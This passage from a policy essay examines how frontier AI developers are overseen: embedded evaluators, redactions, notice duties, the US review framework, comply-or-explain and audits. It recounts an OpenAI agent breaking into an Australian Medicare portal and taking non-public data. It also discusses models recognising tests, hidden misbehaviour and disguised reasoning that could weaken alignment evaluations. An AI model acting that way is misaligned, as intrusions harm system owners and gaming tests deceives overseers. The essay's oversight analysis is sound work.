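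METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later under a wider redaction rule. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, as OpenAI could in the summer, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. A developer with such a broad right can remove a lot from a report on how fast it does research, since much of the evidence is commercially sensitive. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

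Outside access has already limited what Anthropic can claim not to know. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic did not have to slow down as a result, but it could no longer make its more comfortable wording the only public account.

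OpenAI signed agreements with its four pilot assessors on 16 November. It offers each of them some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs, but that is less than Altman had pledged. The terms Mowshowitz quotes vary by assessor. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can confirm it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and decide what to prioritise within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. The Frontier Model Forum's term for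 such work is supplementation.

Critics doubt that any of this amounts to oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. The main objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

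The point about authority is correct, and better publication terms do not change that. The point about closeness is harder to judge. METR's willingness to correct Anthropic's August figure counts against it, but one correction does not show how METR would treat a finding that threatened a release. Gyges also wrote a month before the October terms appeared, and underrates what an adviser without authority can do just by publishing a private estimate.

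A week after Anthropic's announcement, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, mainly questioned whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight. Just Security, which published the essay, summarised its conclusion as a call for more work to make evaluation meaningful, viable, effective and transparent. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Its ban on vetoing METR's reports partly addresses transparency, though the redactions in November weakened that protection. Effectiveness depends on what happens after METR reports a finding.

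### Where a finding can go

Charnock and colleagues describe four options for escalating a serious finding: having no formal procedure, or having one that sends the finding to a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body. Without a procedure, the biosecurity institute's warning might reach only the employee who arranged the institute's visit. If a procedure sent the warning to a senior safety employee, that person at least could not deny having received it.

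Only escalation to an oversight body or a government reliably gets the warning to people other than those who planned the release. It can also change the decision if the recipient has the power to intervene. OpenAI's board, for example, has the authority to reverse a safety decision, so an adviser with direct access to the board can ask it to use that veto. The institute still could not compel the board to act.

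Charnock and colleagues recommend combining the options. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Particularly serious concerns would go to government if everything else failed. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, which would move the arrangement beyond consultation towards "comply or explain".

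### How consultation fails, and the signs

Late access is the easiest failure to detect if the adviser is allowed to publish when it got access. In 2025, METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model, less than it had for its predecessor o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Narrow scope is harder to notice, because a report on a small question can be thorough and accurate. One test is to compare the questions an adviser answered with those it would have chosen itself. This is possible for the Hugging Face investigation because on 28 July 2026, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published an outline of what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover. The agreement omitted three of the outline's topics: whether the behaviour was part of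 a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Six days would not have been enough to cover all three, but these topics bear most directly on whether a company should keep using its models.

A developer may also cite an adviser as if it had endorsed the product, naming the tester but omitting the result. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute about o3, OpenAI listed METR among the organisations that added an "additional layer of validation" for key risks, although METR felt it had too little time to test the model. OpenAI did say that assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates, so its answer may be accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that METR was dissatisfied.

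Some findings have no recorded response. An outsider can look for them by comparing an adviser's recommendations with the developer's later documents. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* does this using publicly available evidence of how companies responded. A missing response is ambiguous, though. Anthropic patched "some" of the flaws that Rein found, and the public cannot tell whether it ignored the others, fixed them later or had good reason to leave them. The company should not publish a list of unfixed flaws, because that would help attackers, but it could let METR publish how many remain.

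Evaluators also need a specific claim that their findings could contradict. Cotra (2026), who was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo's agreement partly meets this objection by naming four claims for Apollo to assess, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. But Cotra also argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. So even when a claim is specific, nobody may know how to test it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

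An adviser that needs to be invited back may soften its conclusions without disclosing it. METR disclosed a similar pressure in a footnote to the Hugging Face report. The investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls they made while editing the text and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. A contractual right to return, regardless of what the first report contained, would remove much of this pressure.

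## Notification: outsiders are told in time to act

When consultation is voluntary, a developer can avoid an awkward opinion by not asking for one. Under a duty to notify, the developer must tell outsiders but still doesn't need their answer. The duty limits how long the developer can keep a danger to itself and, if there is a waiting period, how soon it can go ahead. Any further effect depends on what the recipients can do with the information.

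### The parts of a notice duty

A complete clause for the invented case might read: "Within three days of any trial in which volunteers do better with the model than without it, the company shall send the institute the results and the planned release date. It shall not release the model until 30 days after the institute receives them."

The trial result triggers the duty to notify, and the deadline is three days. If the clause instead required notice "when the model reaches the threshold", the company would not have to notify anyone until it had ruled that the model had reached it, and outsiders might dispute that ruling. The notice goes to the institute, which can advise and perhaps publish. A health ministry with legal powers over dangerous products could do more with the same notice. The notice includes the release date so that the institute knows how long it has to act.

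The waiting period gives the recipient time to use whatever other powers it has. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days, which the agencies can extend by demanding more information. The agencies generally need a court order to block the deal, and the wait gives them time to seek one. A waiting period that nobody can extend favours the developer, which may proceed as soon as the period ends.

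Developers can notify outsiders before a decision, after it, or after an incident. Outsiders can help prevent a release only if they are told beforehand, but those told afterwards can still warn users, prepare defences or press for withdrawal. Notice of an incident lets victims repair the damage and lets others judge whether the developer's safeguards work. The deadline for reporting an incident usually runs from its discovery, so a developer that is slow to look for incidents can report them months after they happen and still comply.

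The effect of notification depends on the recipient's other powers, as the earlier figures for the invented case show. The developer gains 20 by releasing the model without the safeguard and 10 by releasing it with the safeguard. Suppose the recipient is an agency that can block releases under some other law and would block an unsafeguarded one with probability *q*. Leaving out the safeguard is then worth 20(1 − *q*), so the developer installs it once *q* exceeds 50%. If the agency acts just after launch, before any accident, and the developer also loses 20 from refunds and departing customers, leaving out the safeguard is worth 20 − 40*q*, so the developer installs it once *q* exceeds 25%.

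### CAISI's agreements and the June order

The 2026 US arrangement provides for notice before release but, on paper, obliges nobody to give it. On 5 May, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just what it refuses to do. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements, in place since 2024, as ongoing and updated. NIST's announcement refers to information-sharing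 and "voluntary product improvements", but mentions no duty to submit every model, no waiting period and no consequence if a model does badly.

The same announcement called CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in the government. Four weeks later, the executive order of 2 June gave the most important decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who determines which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order does not name CAISI, though it gives NIST's director a consulting role. That month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

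Under the White House order, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's access period comes before the planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. A model that the company uses only internally has no such release date, so the order does not set a time by which the government should see it.

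The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, in section 3(c), also covers preclearance and permits. Section 3 gives nobody a new power to refuse a release, but it does not stop agencies from using powers they already have, and section 5 preserves every authority they hold by law. An essay on Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without an existing statute or a new one, and that the courts would have quickly blocked any attempt. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department invoked existing export-control law against two of Anthropic's models.

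The order contains no procedure for objections. Testers who find a danger can tell the developer, but the order does not entitle them to an answer, an extension or a delay. If the access period ends before they finish, the developer may go ahead as if they had approved. Developers have little protection either. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company left waiting for a reply could not sue under it.

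### The unpublished framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that White House officials met their 1 August deadline for the framework after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Officials have not published the framework. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the government identified a seven-page document dated 31 July and withheld it along with 29 other records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited national security, among other grounds.

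Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on meetings at the White House on 4 August. The companies that attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. If that limit covers the developer's own staff, the framework restricts some internal use as well as release. Officials from across the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

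The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A day after that news, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding them. The case for adding them is strong because nobody can recall published weights, so only notice before release leaves time to prevent harm.

Secrecy also weakens the scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a concern that companies that officials have not briefed may stay out because they know too little about the scheme. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public benchmark of hacking ability could help developers train their models to pass it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted in The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the scheme works.

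The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection. The NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch an error. The paper recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, and publishing criteria for trusted partners. Government agencies would keep the final say. These changes would improve the threshold decision but leave open what happens when a tester objects to a release.

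### Models that have gone through review

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out several weeks before the framework was ready. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it released the models on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events. Hours after OpenAI's announcement in June, Anthropic said that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

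There is less evidence about the period since August. On 1 September, Protect Democracy's lawyers told the court that new models were moving through the review, but did not name them (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the government's index of withheld records lists 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Some form of clearance therefore continued after officials had finished the framework, but the index doesn't name the models or the companies. The government took the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose names and officials approve them. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things the public did not know.

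The Center for American Progress concludes, much as Hyperdimensional did in June, that the voluntary scheme has become a licensing system in practice. That description fits GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave up its planned launch when officials asked and held back the broad release until they agreed, although the order required neither. Advance notice gave officials time to make their request, and OpenAI probably found it hard to refuse because two weeks earlier the government had used export controls to force a rival's models off the market. In the terms of the invented case, OpenAI had reason to think that *q* was high. It is unclear whether later models faced the same pressure because the records remain secret.

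Notice can affect when developers release models, even without a threat. Soon after the order, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access.

The British experience suggests that developers may withhold models when the recipient has less power. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The companies may have had less to fear from the British government than from the US government. But the US framework may also restrict sharing with foreign governments, which is another of the open questions Conner lists, so the comparison doesn't establish that the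 difference in power was the reason.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

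| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. | 92 |

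Services Australia had the clearest claim to be told, since the agent had broken into its system, but no rule clearly gave it a right to prompt notice. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though the breach has strengthened the government's case for introducing one in 2027. Australia's general data-breach scheme requires organisations that hold personal information to report breaches, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed any such information. California and the EU require developers to report certain serious incidents, but to their own authorities. OpenAI therefore seems to have decided for itself when and how to tell Australia, and whom to tell.

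*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay in disclosure. The delay had several causes, and a notice duty would have fixed only some of them. OpenAI documented the incident after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If it did not know about the breach until then, a deadline running from discovery would not have shortened the first seven weeks or so. OpenAI then took 29 days to email Services Australia, which is harder to excuse. Under a three-day deadline, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw after receiving the email, so it could probably have confirmed it by about 20 August. Until the agency fixed the flaw, anyone else who discovered it could have used it too.

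The breach potentially affected three more government systems, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Their operators also lost time they could have spent checking them. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, two weeks after OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach. The report did not cover a wider pattern, but readers would have had good reason to ask about one if they had known that another OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal a few weeks before that attack.

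Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. In the email, OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", although it explained that a model had used the flaw to read internal files and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The news then took more than a week to reach the officials who coordinate national cyber security. A rule requiring OpenAI to notify those officials directly would have removed most of that last delay. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, since no rule governed when the company could publish.

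Prompt notice would have helped Australia, even though it would not have given the country any power to stop OpenAI from running such agents, because Services Australia needed nobody's permission to repair its own portal. Notice of an incident can therefore protect a victim that has no authority over the developer, but a recipient gains little from notice of a planned release that it can neither influence nor prepare for.

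### Signs of a weak notice duty

A notification trigger that only the developer can see is a serious weakness, because the recipient can then infer very little from silence. Before OpenAI's email, the Australian government could not have known whether there had been no incidents or OpenAI had not finished looking for them. One remedy is to require reports on fixed dates, even when there is nothing to report, and to let an outside assessor check them against the developer's logs. The US framework also has the opposite problem. The government shares its classified threshold only "as appropriate", so a developer may not know that its model is covered unless it asks.

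A recipient without enough staff may receive every notice on time and do nothing with it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that the government had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts it needed to review models, PYMNTS reported. Axios reported that CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, was pushed out that spring after four days. The time between a notice and the recipient's first substantive question is a useful measure. If successive review periods pass without questions, the models may all be safe, or nobody may be examining them.

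Notice may also come too late for the developer to easily postpone the release. One warning sign is a launch date announced before the notice goes out. Axios reported that officials at the August meetings encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers then examine a model close to the one customers will get, but the developer may already have promised it to those customers. In the invented case, the company has 42 days until release and would have to submit the model within 12 days to leave time for a full 30-day review. If the institute found a fault on day 25 of the review, the company would have five days to fix it or postpone the launch.

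Notifying outsiders twice would reduce this problem, once when a trial first suggests danger and again when the model is nearly final. A powerful recipient can manage with only the later notice, as the US government did when it changed OpenAI's launch plans for GPT-5.6. A weaker recipient needs the earlier notice, while the developer can still change its plans easily.

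## Comply or explain: the developer must answer a review

An outside body that only receives notice may report a danger and get no reply. Under comply or explain, the developer must publicly give its reasons if it rejects the body's recommendation. The developer still makes the decision, so the arrangement works only if someone reads the reasons and can impose consequences on the developer for bad ones.

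A clause for the invented case might read: "Within 14 days of receiving the institute's recommendation, and before any release, the company shall either adopt it or publish it in full with specific reasons for refusing." Without "before any release", the company could launch first and explain later, and without "in full", it could answer a milder version of the advice. The requirement that reasons be "specific" is the hardest to enforce, because only readers can judge whether a reason is specific enough.

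### The Cadbury code and its audience

The approach comes from British company law reform. In 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, and its work became more urgent after the bank BCCI and Robert Maxwell's business empire collapsed. The committee's December 1992 report contained a code of good practice for boards. One provision advised companies to divide responsibilities at the top so that no individual had unfettered power of decision. The stock exchange required listed companies to state whether they complied with the code and to give reasons for any departure, but no statute made them follow it.

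Comply or explain was attractive because it was flexible. A small company might have a good reason to let one person be both chair and chief executive, which a fixed rule would have forbidden. The same argument applies to AI, where a recommended test may be out of date by the time a rule requires it.

Evidence from company boards suggests that "comply or explain" is better at producing compliance than useful explanations. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that gave shareholders little information. The European Commission's 2011 green paper on corporate governance, drawing on a study of listed companies across the EU, reported that companies did not adequately explain over 60% of their departures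 from recommendations. Some companies only announced the departure and gave no reason.

Investors may have judged companies by their results rather than by their reasons for departing from the code. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, looked at large British companies that repeatedly departed from it and suggested that investors tolerated this when the share price was doing well. Results are a poor guide when the danger is a rare catastrophe, because a developer that takes a reckless risk will usually have excellent results until the accident.

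An AI developer's shareholders may also have less reason to challenge its explanation. Under the Cadbury code, shareholders could sell their shares or vote against directors, and they stood to lose money if the board was badly run. In the invented case, other people bear 1,600 of the 2,000 that an accident would cost. If the company explained that the safeguard costs 70 and saves it only 60, a shareholder might accept that as a good reason. The explanation therefore has to reach people who care about the other 1,600, such as customers, employees, journalists or legislators, and they need some way to penalize the company.

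We can calculate how attentive readers must be for the developer to comply. Suppose readers see through a bad explanation with probability *r*, and the developer loses 40 when they do. Refusing the recommendation is then worth 20 − 40*r* and following it is worth 10, so the developer complies once *r* exceeds 25%. Boilerplate lowers *r*, and so does redaction, because even a careful reader can't tell a good reason from a bad one if the evidence is secret.

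### The Meta Oversight Board

The nearest working example in technology is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its recommendations about Meta's policies are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

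A case from 2023 illustrates the difference. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta had left it up as newsworthy. The board overruled Meta, which then removed the video. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta declined, explaining that a suspension would be inconsistent with its policies, so he could still post new videos.

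By the board's count in late 2025, Meta had implemented or reported progress on about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable record for advice Meta could refuse, but it somewhat overstates how well the arrangement works, because it includes unfinished work and counts small and large changes equally. A company can accept many easy recommendations while refusing the few that would lose it users or revenue. A board that wants influence may also learn to recommend what the company is likely to accept. A fairer measure would be how often Meta accepted recommendations it had initially opposed.

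The effect of the board's right to an answer also depends on when it reviews a decision. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct without first asking the board for advice. That April the board criticised the changes as hasty and recommended that Meta assess their effects on human rights. Meta then had to respond, but the new rules had already been in force for three months. Under a similar arrangement, a developer could release a model before any review and still fully meet its duty by responding to the criticism afterwards.

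The comparison with AI has limits. Anyone can look at a disputed post and judge Meta's explanation, but few people can assess a laboratory trial, and the AI developer may have good reason to withhold the details.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's published safety policy has detailed rules for outside review of the company's risk reports. These rules, set out in the table, contain most of the parts of a comply-or-explain scheme.

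| Question | What the policy provides |
|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | Anthropic must arrange one if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. |
| Who picks the reviewer? | Anthropic does, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. |
| When does the reviewer get the report? | Within a week of the board and the trust. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. |
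| What does the reviewer see? | The whole report, apart from redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. |
| What does the reviewer publish? | Its view of the evidence, reasoning and redactions, any disagreements, and recommendations for reducing risk. |
| Must Anthropic respond? | No clause requires it. |

The trigger for compulsory external review is narrow. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would conclude this if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation were dramatically speeding up AI progress. The definition does not mention biological weapons, so in the invented case, a company with these rules could decide that its model had crossed the biological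 threshold and still not need an external review, unless the same report also covered a highly capable model.

The trust's right to request a review, which Anthropic added in April 2026, is much broader because it does not depend on any threshold. This right makes the trust the most important outsider in the scheme. But the policy lets a review at the trust's request be "public or private", so the trust may have to settle for a private one, which may persuade the trustees but can't create public pressure over a weak explanation.

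The conflict rules bar individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The policy defines a close personal relationship as one involving family, romance or a shared home. Friendship doesn't count, so the social ties that Gyges objected to at METR would not disqualify a reviewer.

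The review's main weakness as a way to influence a release is its timing. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report, along with any deployment plans, before the company sends it to the board and the trust. The external reviewers may receive it a week after that and comment 30 days later, when the decision could be more than five weeks old. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the external review before the board and trust conduct theirs, and may later require this, but the external review would still come after the executives' approval.

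Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the rules on external review of risk reports don't cover this analysis. A new model might therefore be on sale for months before an outsider reviews the case for deploying it.

The policy falls short of comply or explain because a reviewer can publish a recommendation and Anthropic can leave it unanswered without breaking any rule. In its next risk report, Anthropic must describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it could do both without mentioning the reviewer. By the definitions used here, the arrangement is consultation, though the reviewer has an unusually strong right to publish.

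Anthropic is cautious because no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, which the company calls an experiment. That is a fair reason not to promise to obey reviewers, but a weak reason not to promise to answer them. A short addition to the policy would be enough: "Within 30 days of a review, we will publish our response to each recommendation." Keeping this promise would take some staff time and occasionally embarrass Anthropic.

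Anthropic must share the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who would know whether its public response to a review matched the evidence. The policy also bars non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. If a weak explanation led some of those employees to complain or leave, that could hurt Anthropic more than a critical newspaper article would.

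### What published reviews have changed

METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports show how the practice works. The earliest was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where sabotage means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

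The review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative, because the report changed while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) first received a version dated 11 February and later one dated 3 March, and published a review of each on 12 March. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

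METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over its alignment assessment, the tests meant to detect whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR thought that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that similar behaviour might remain undetected. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness and disguised reasoning more deeply.

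METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, but it told readers to rely on its review of the February version because that was the version it first received. This was sensible, because if a reviewer publishes only its opinion of a corrected document, the public can't see how good the company's case was when the company first relied on it.

So the report changed, but there is little sign that the review changed what Anthropic did with the model. Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks, and METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that uneventful record. This makes such reviews harder to use for approving releases, because a reviewer asked beforehand would not have the evidence that came from taking the risk.

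Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its case on misalignment. METR's criticism may have prompted this, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic's own policy already mentions that models may learn to detect tests. With a published answer to each recommendation, readers could have seen whether the criticism had any influence.

The August report also partly provides the kind of structured claims Cotra wanted from companies. Its misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An outsider can at least dispute these one at a time, although "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are vague enough that both sides could think they were right.

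METR reviewed that section in October, under weaker terms than the policy describes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. The policy promises that reviewers will be free to publish anything, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct, except confidential information. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after the company's feedback without altering its conclusions. The unused veto still mattered, because if Anthropic had suppressed a harsher review, the public might never have known about it. The reviewers agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and expected later work to follow different terms.

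METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic's threshold decision, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out in November, almost four months after 15 July.

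Comply or explain seems best suited to this kind of dispute. The two sides had seen much of the same evidence and agreed about the danger, but disagreed about whether it met the threshold as worded. A public answer from Anthropic could have shown other developers how it reads its own threshold. It would also have shown whether the company was applying a stricter test than readers of the policy would expect. The same disagreement would matter more if it arose over the threshold that makes external review compulsory, because Anthropic alone would decide whether a review was required.

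Secrecy would limit how much a developer's answer could settle. In its companion assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Readers who cannot see the evidence can learn what Anthropic believes from its explanation, but they have to rely on METR to tell them whether that belief is reasonable. The best arrangement would therefore give the reviewer a right of reply, to say publicly whether the company's explanation fits the evidence both have seen.

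### Compliance reviews and audits

Another kind of review checks whether a company has followed its own rules. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine how an independent party could do this. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to bring some security risk and expense, and possibly to damage the company's reputation. Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea, commissioning a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review covers only procedure, and the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing or answering it.

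A compliance review can establish whether a company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were any good. Suppose the company in the invented case promises to run a biology trial, send the result to its chief executive and record the decision. If it does all three and releases a dangerous model, a compliance reviewer would have to give it a clean report. Compliance reviews are still useful, because outsiders who rely on a promise need to know whether the company kept it.

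Homewood and colleagues pose six design questions, one of which is how the findings affect development and deployment. They compare several options for each question and suggest minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches. The option chosen for the effect of the findings can completely change the reviewer's authority, even if the review itself stays the same. Suppose a reviewer finds that the company in the invented case skipped a test its framework requires.

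- If the finding only informs the executives, the company may release the model anyway, and the review amounts to consultation.
- If the company must run the test or publish its reasons for not running it, the arrangement is comply or explain.
- If the company cannot release the model until it has run the test, the reviewer has conditional sign-off.

Comply or explain suits findings that are open to interpretation, such as whether a test was thorough enough. It makes less sense for a plain breach. If a company promised to run a test and did not, an explanation should not be enough, because the company could then break any promise in the framework as long as it explained why.

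An audit can go further than a compliance review by also checking the company's safety claims and comparing its practices with outside standards. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as outside testers do now. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Audits at this level might be strong enough to support a treaty between states that do not trust each other.

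These levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the auditor's authority. A company could be free to ignore a danger found by an audit at the highest level, while a more modest audit could stop a release if a contract made the release depend on it. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes frontier auditing. Anyone assessing its audit at Google DeepMind should ask what the company must do about an adverse finding, as well as how deeply the auditors could look.

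Higher assurance makes comply or explain work better. If readers know that auditors have checked the underlying facts, a company can't easily dispute those facts to defend a refusal. In the invented case, this raises *r*, the chance that readers recognize a bad explanation.

### The White House accord

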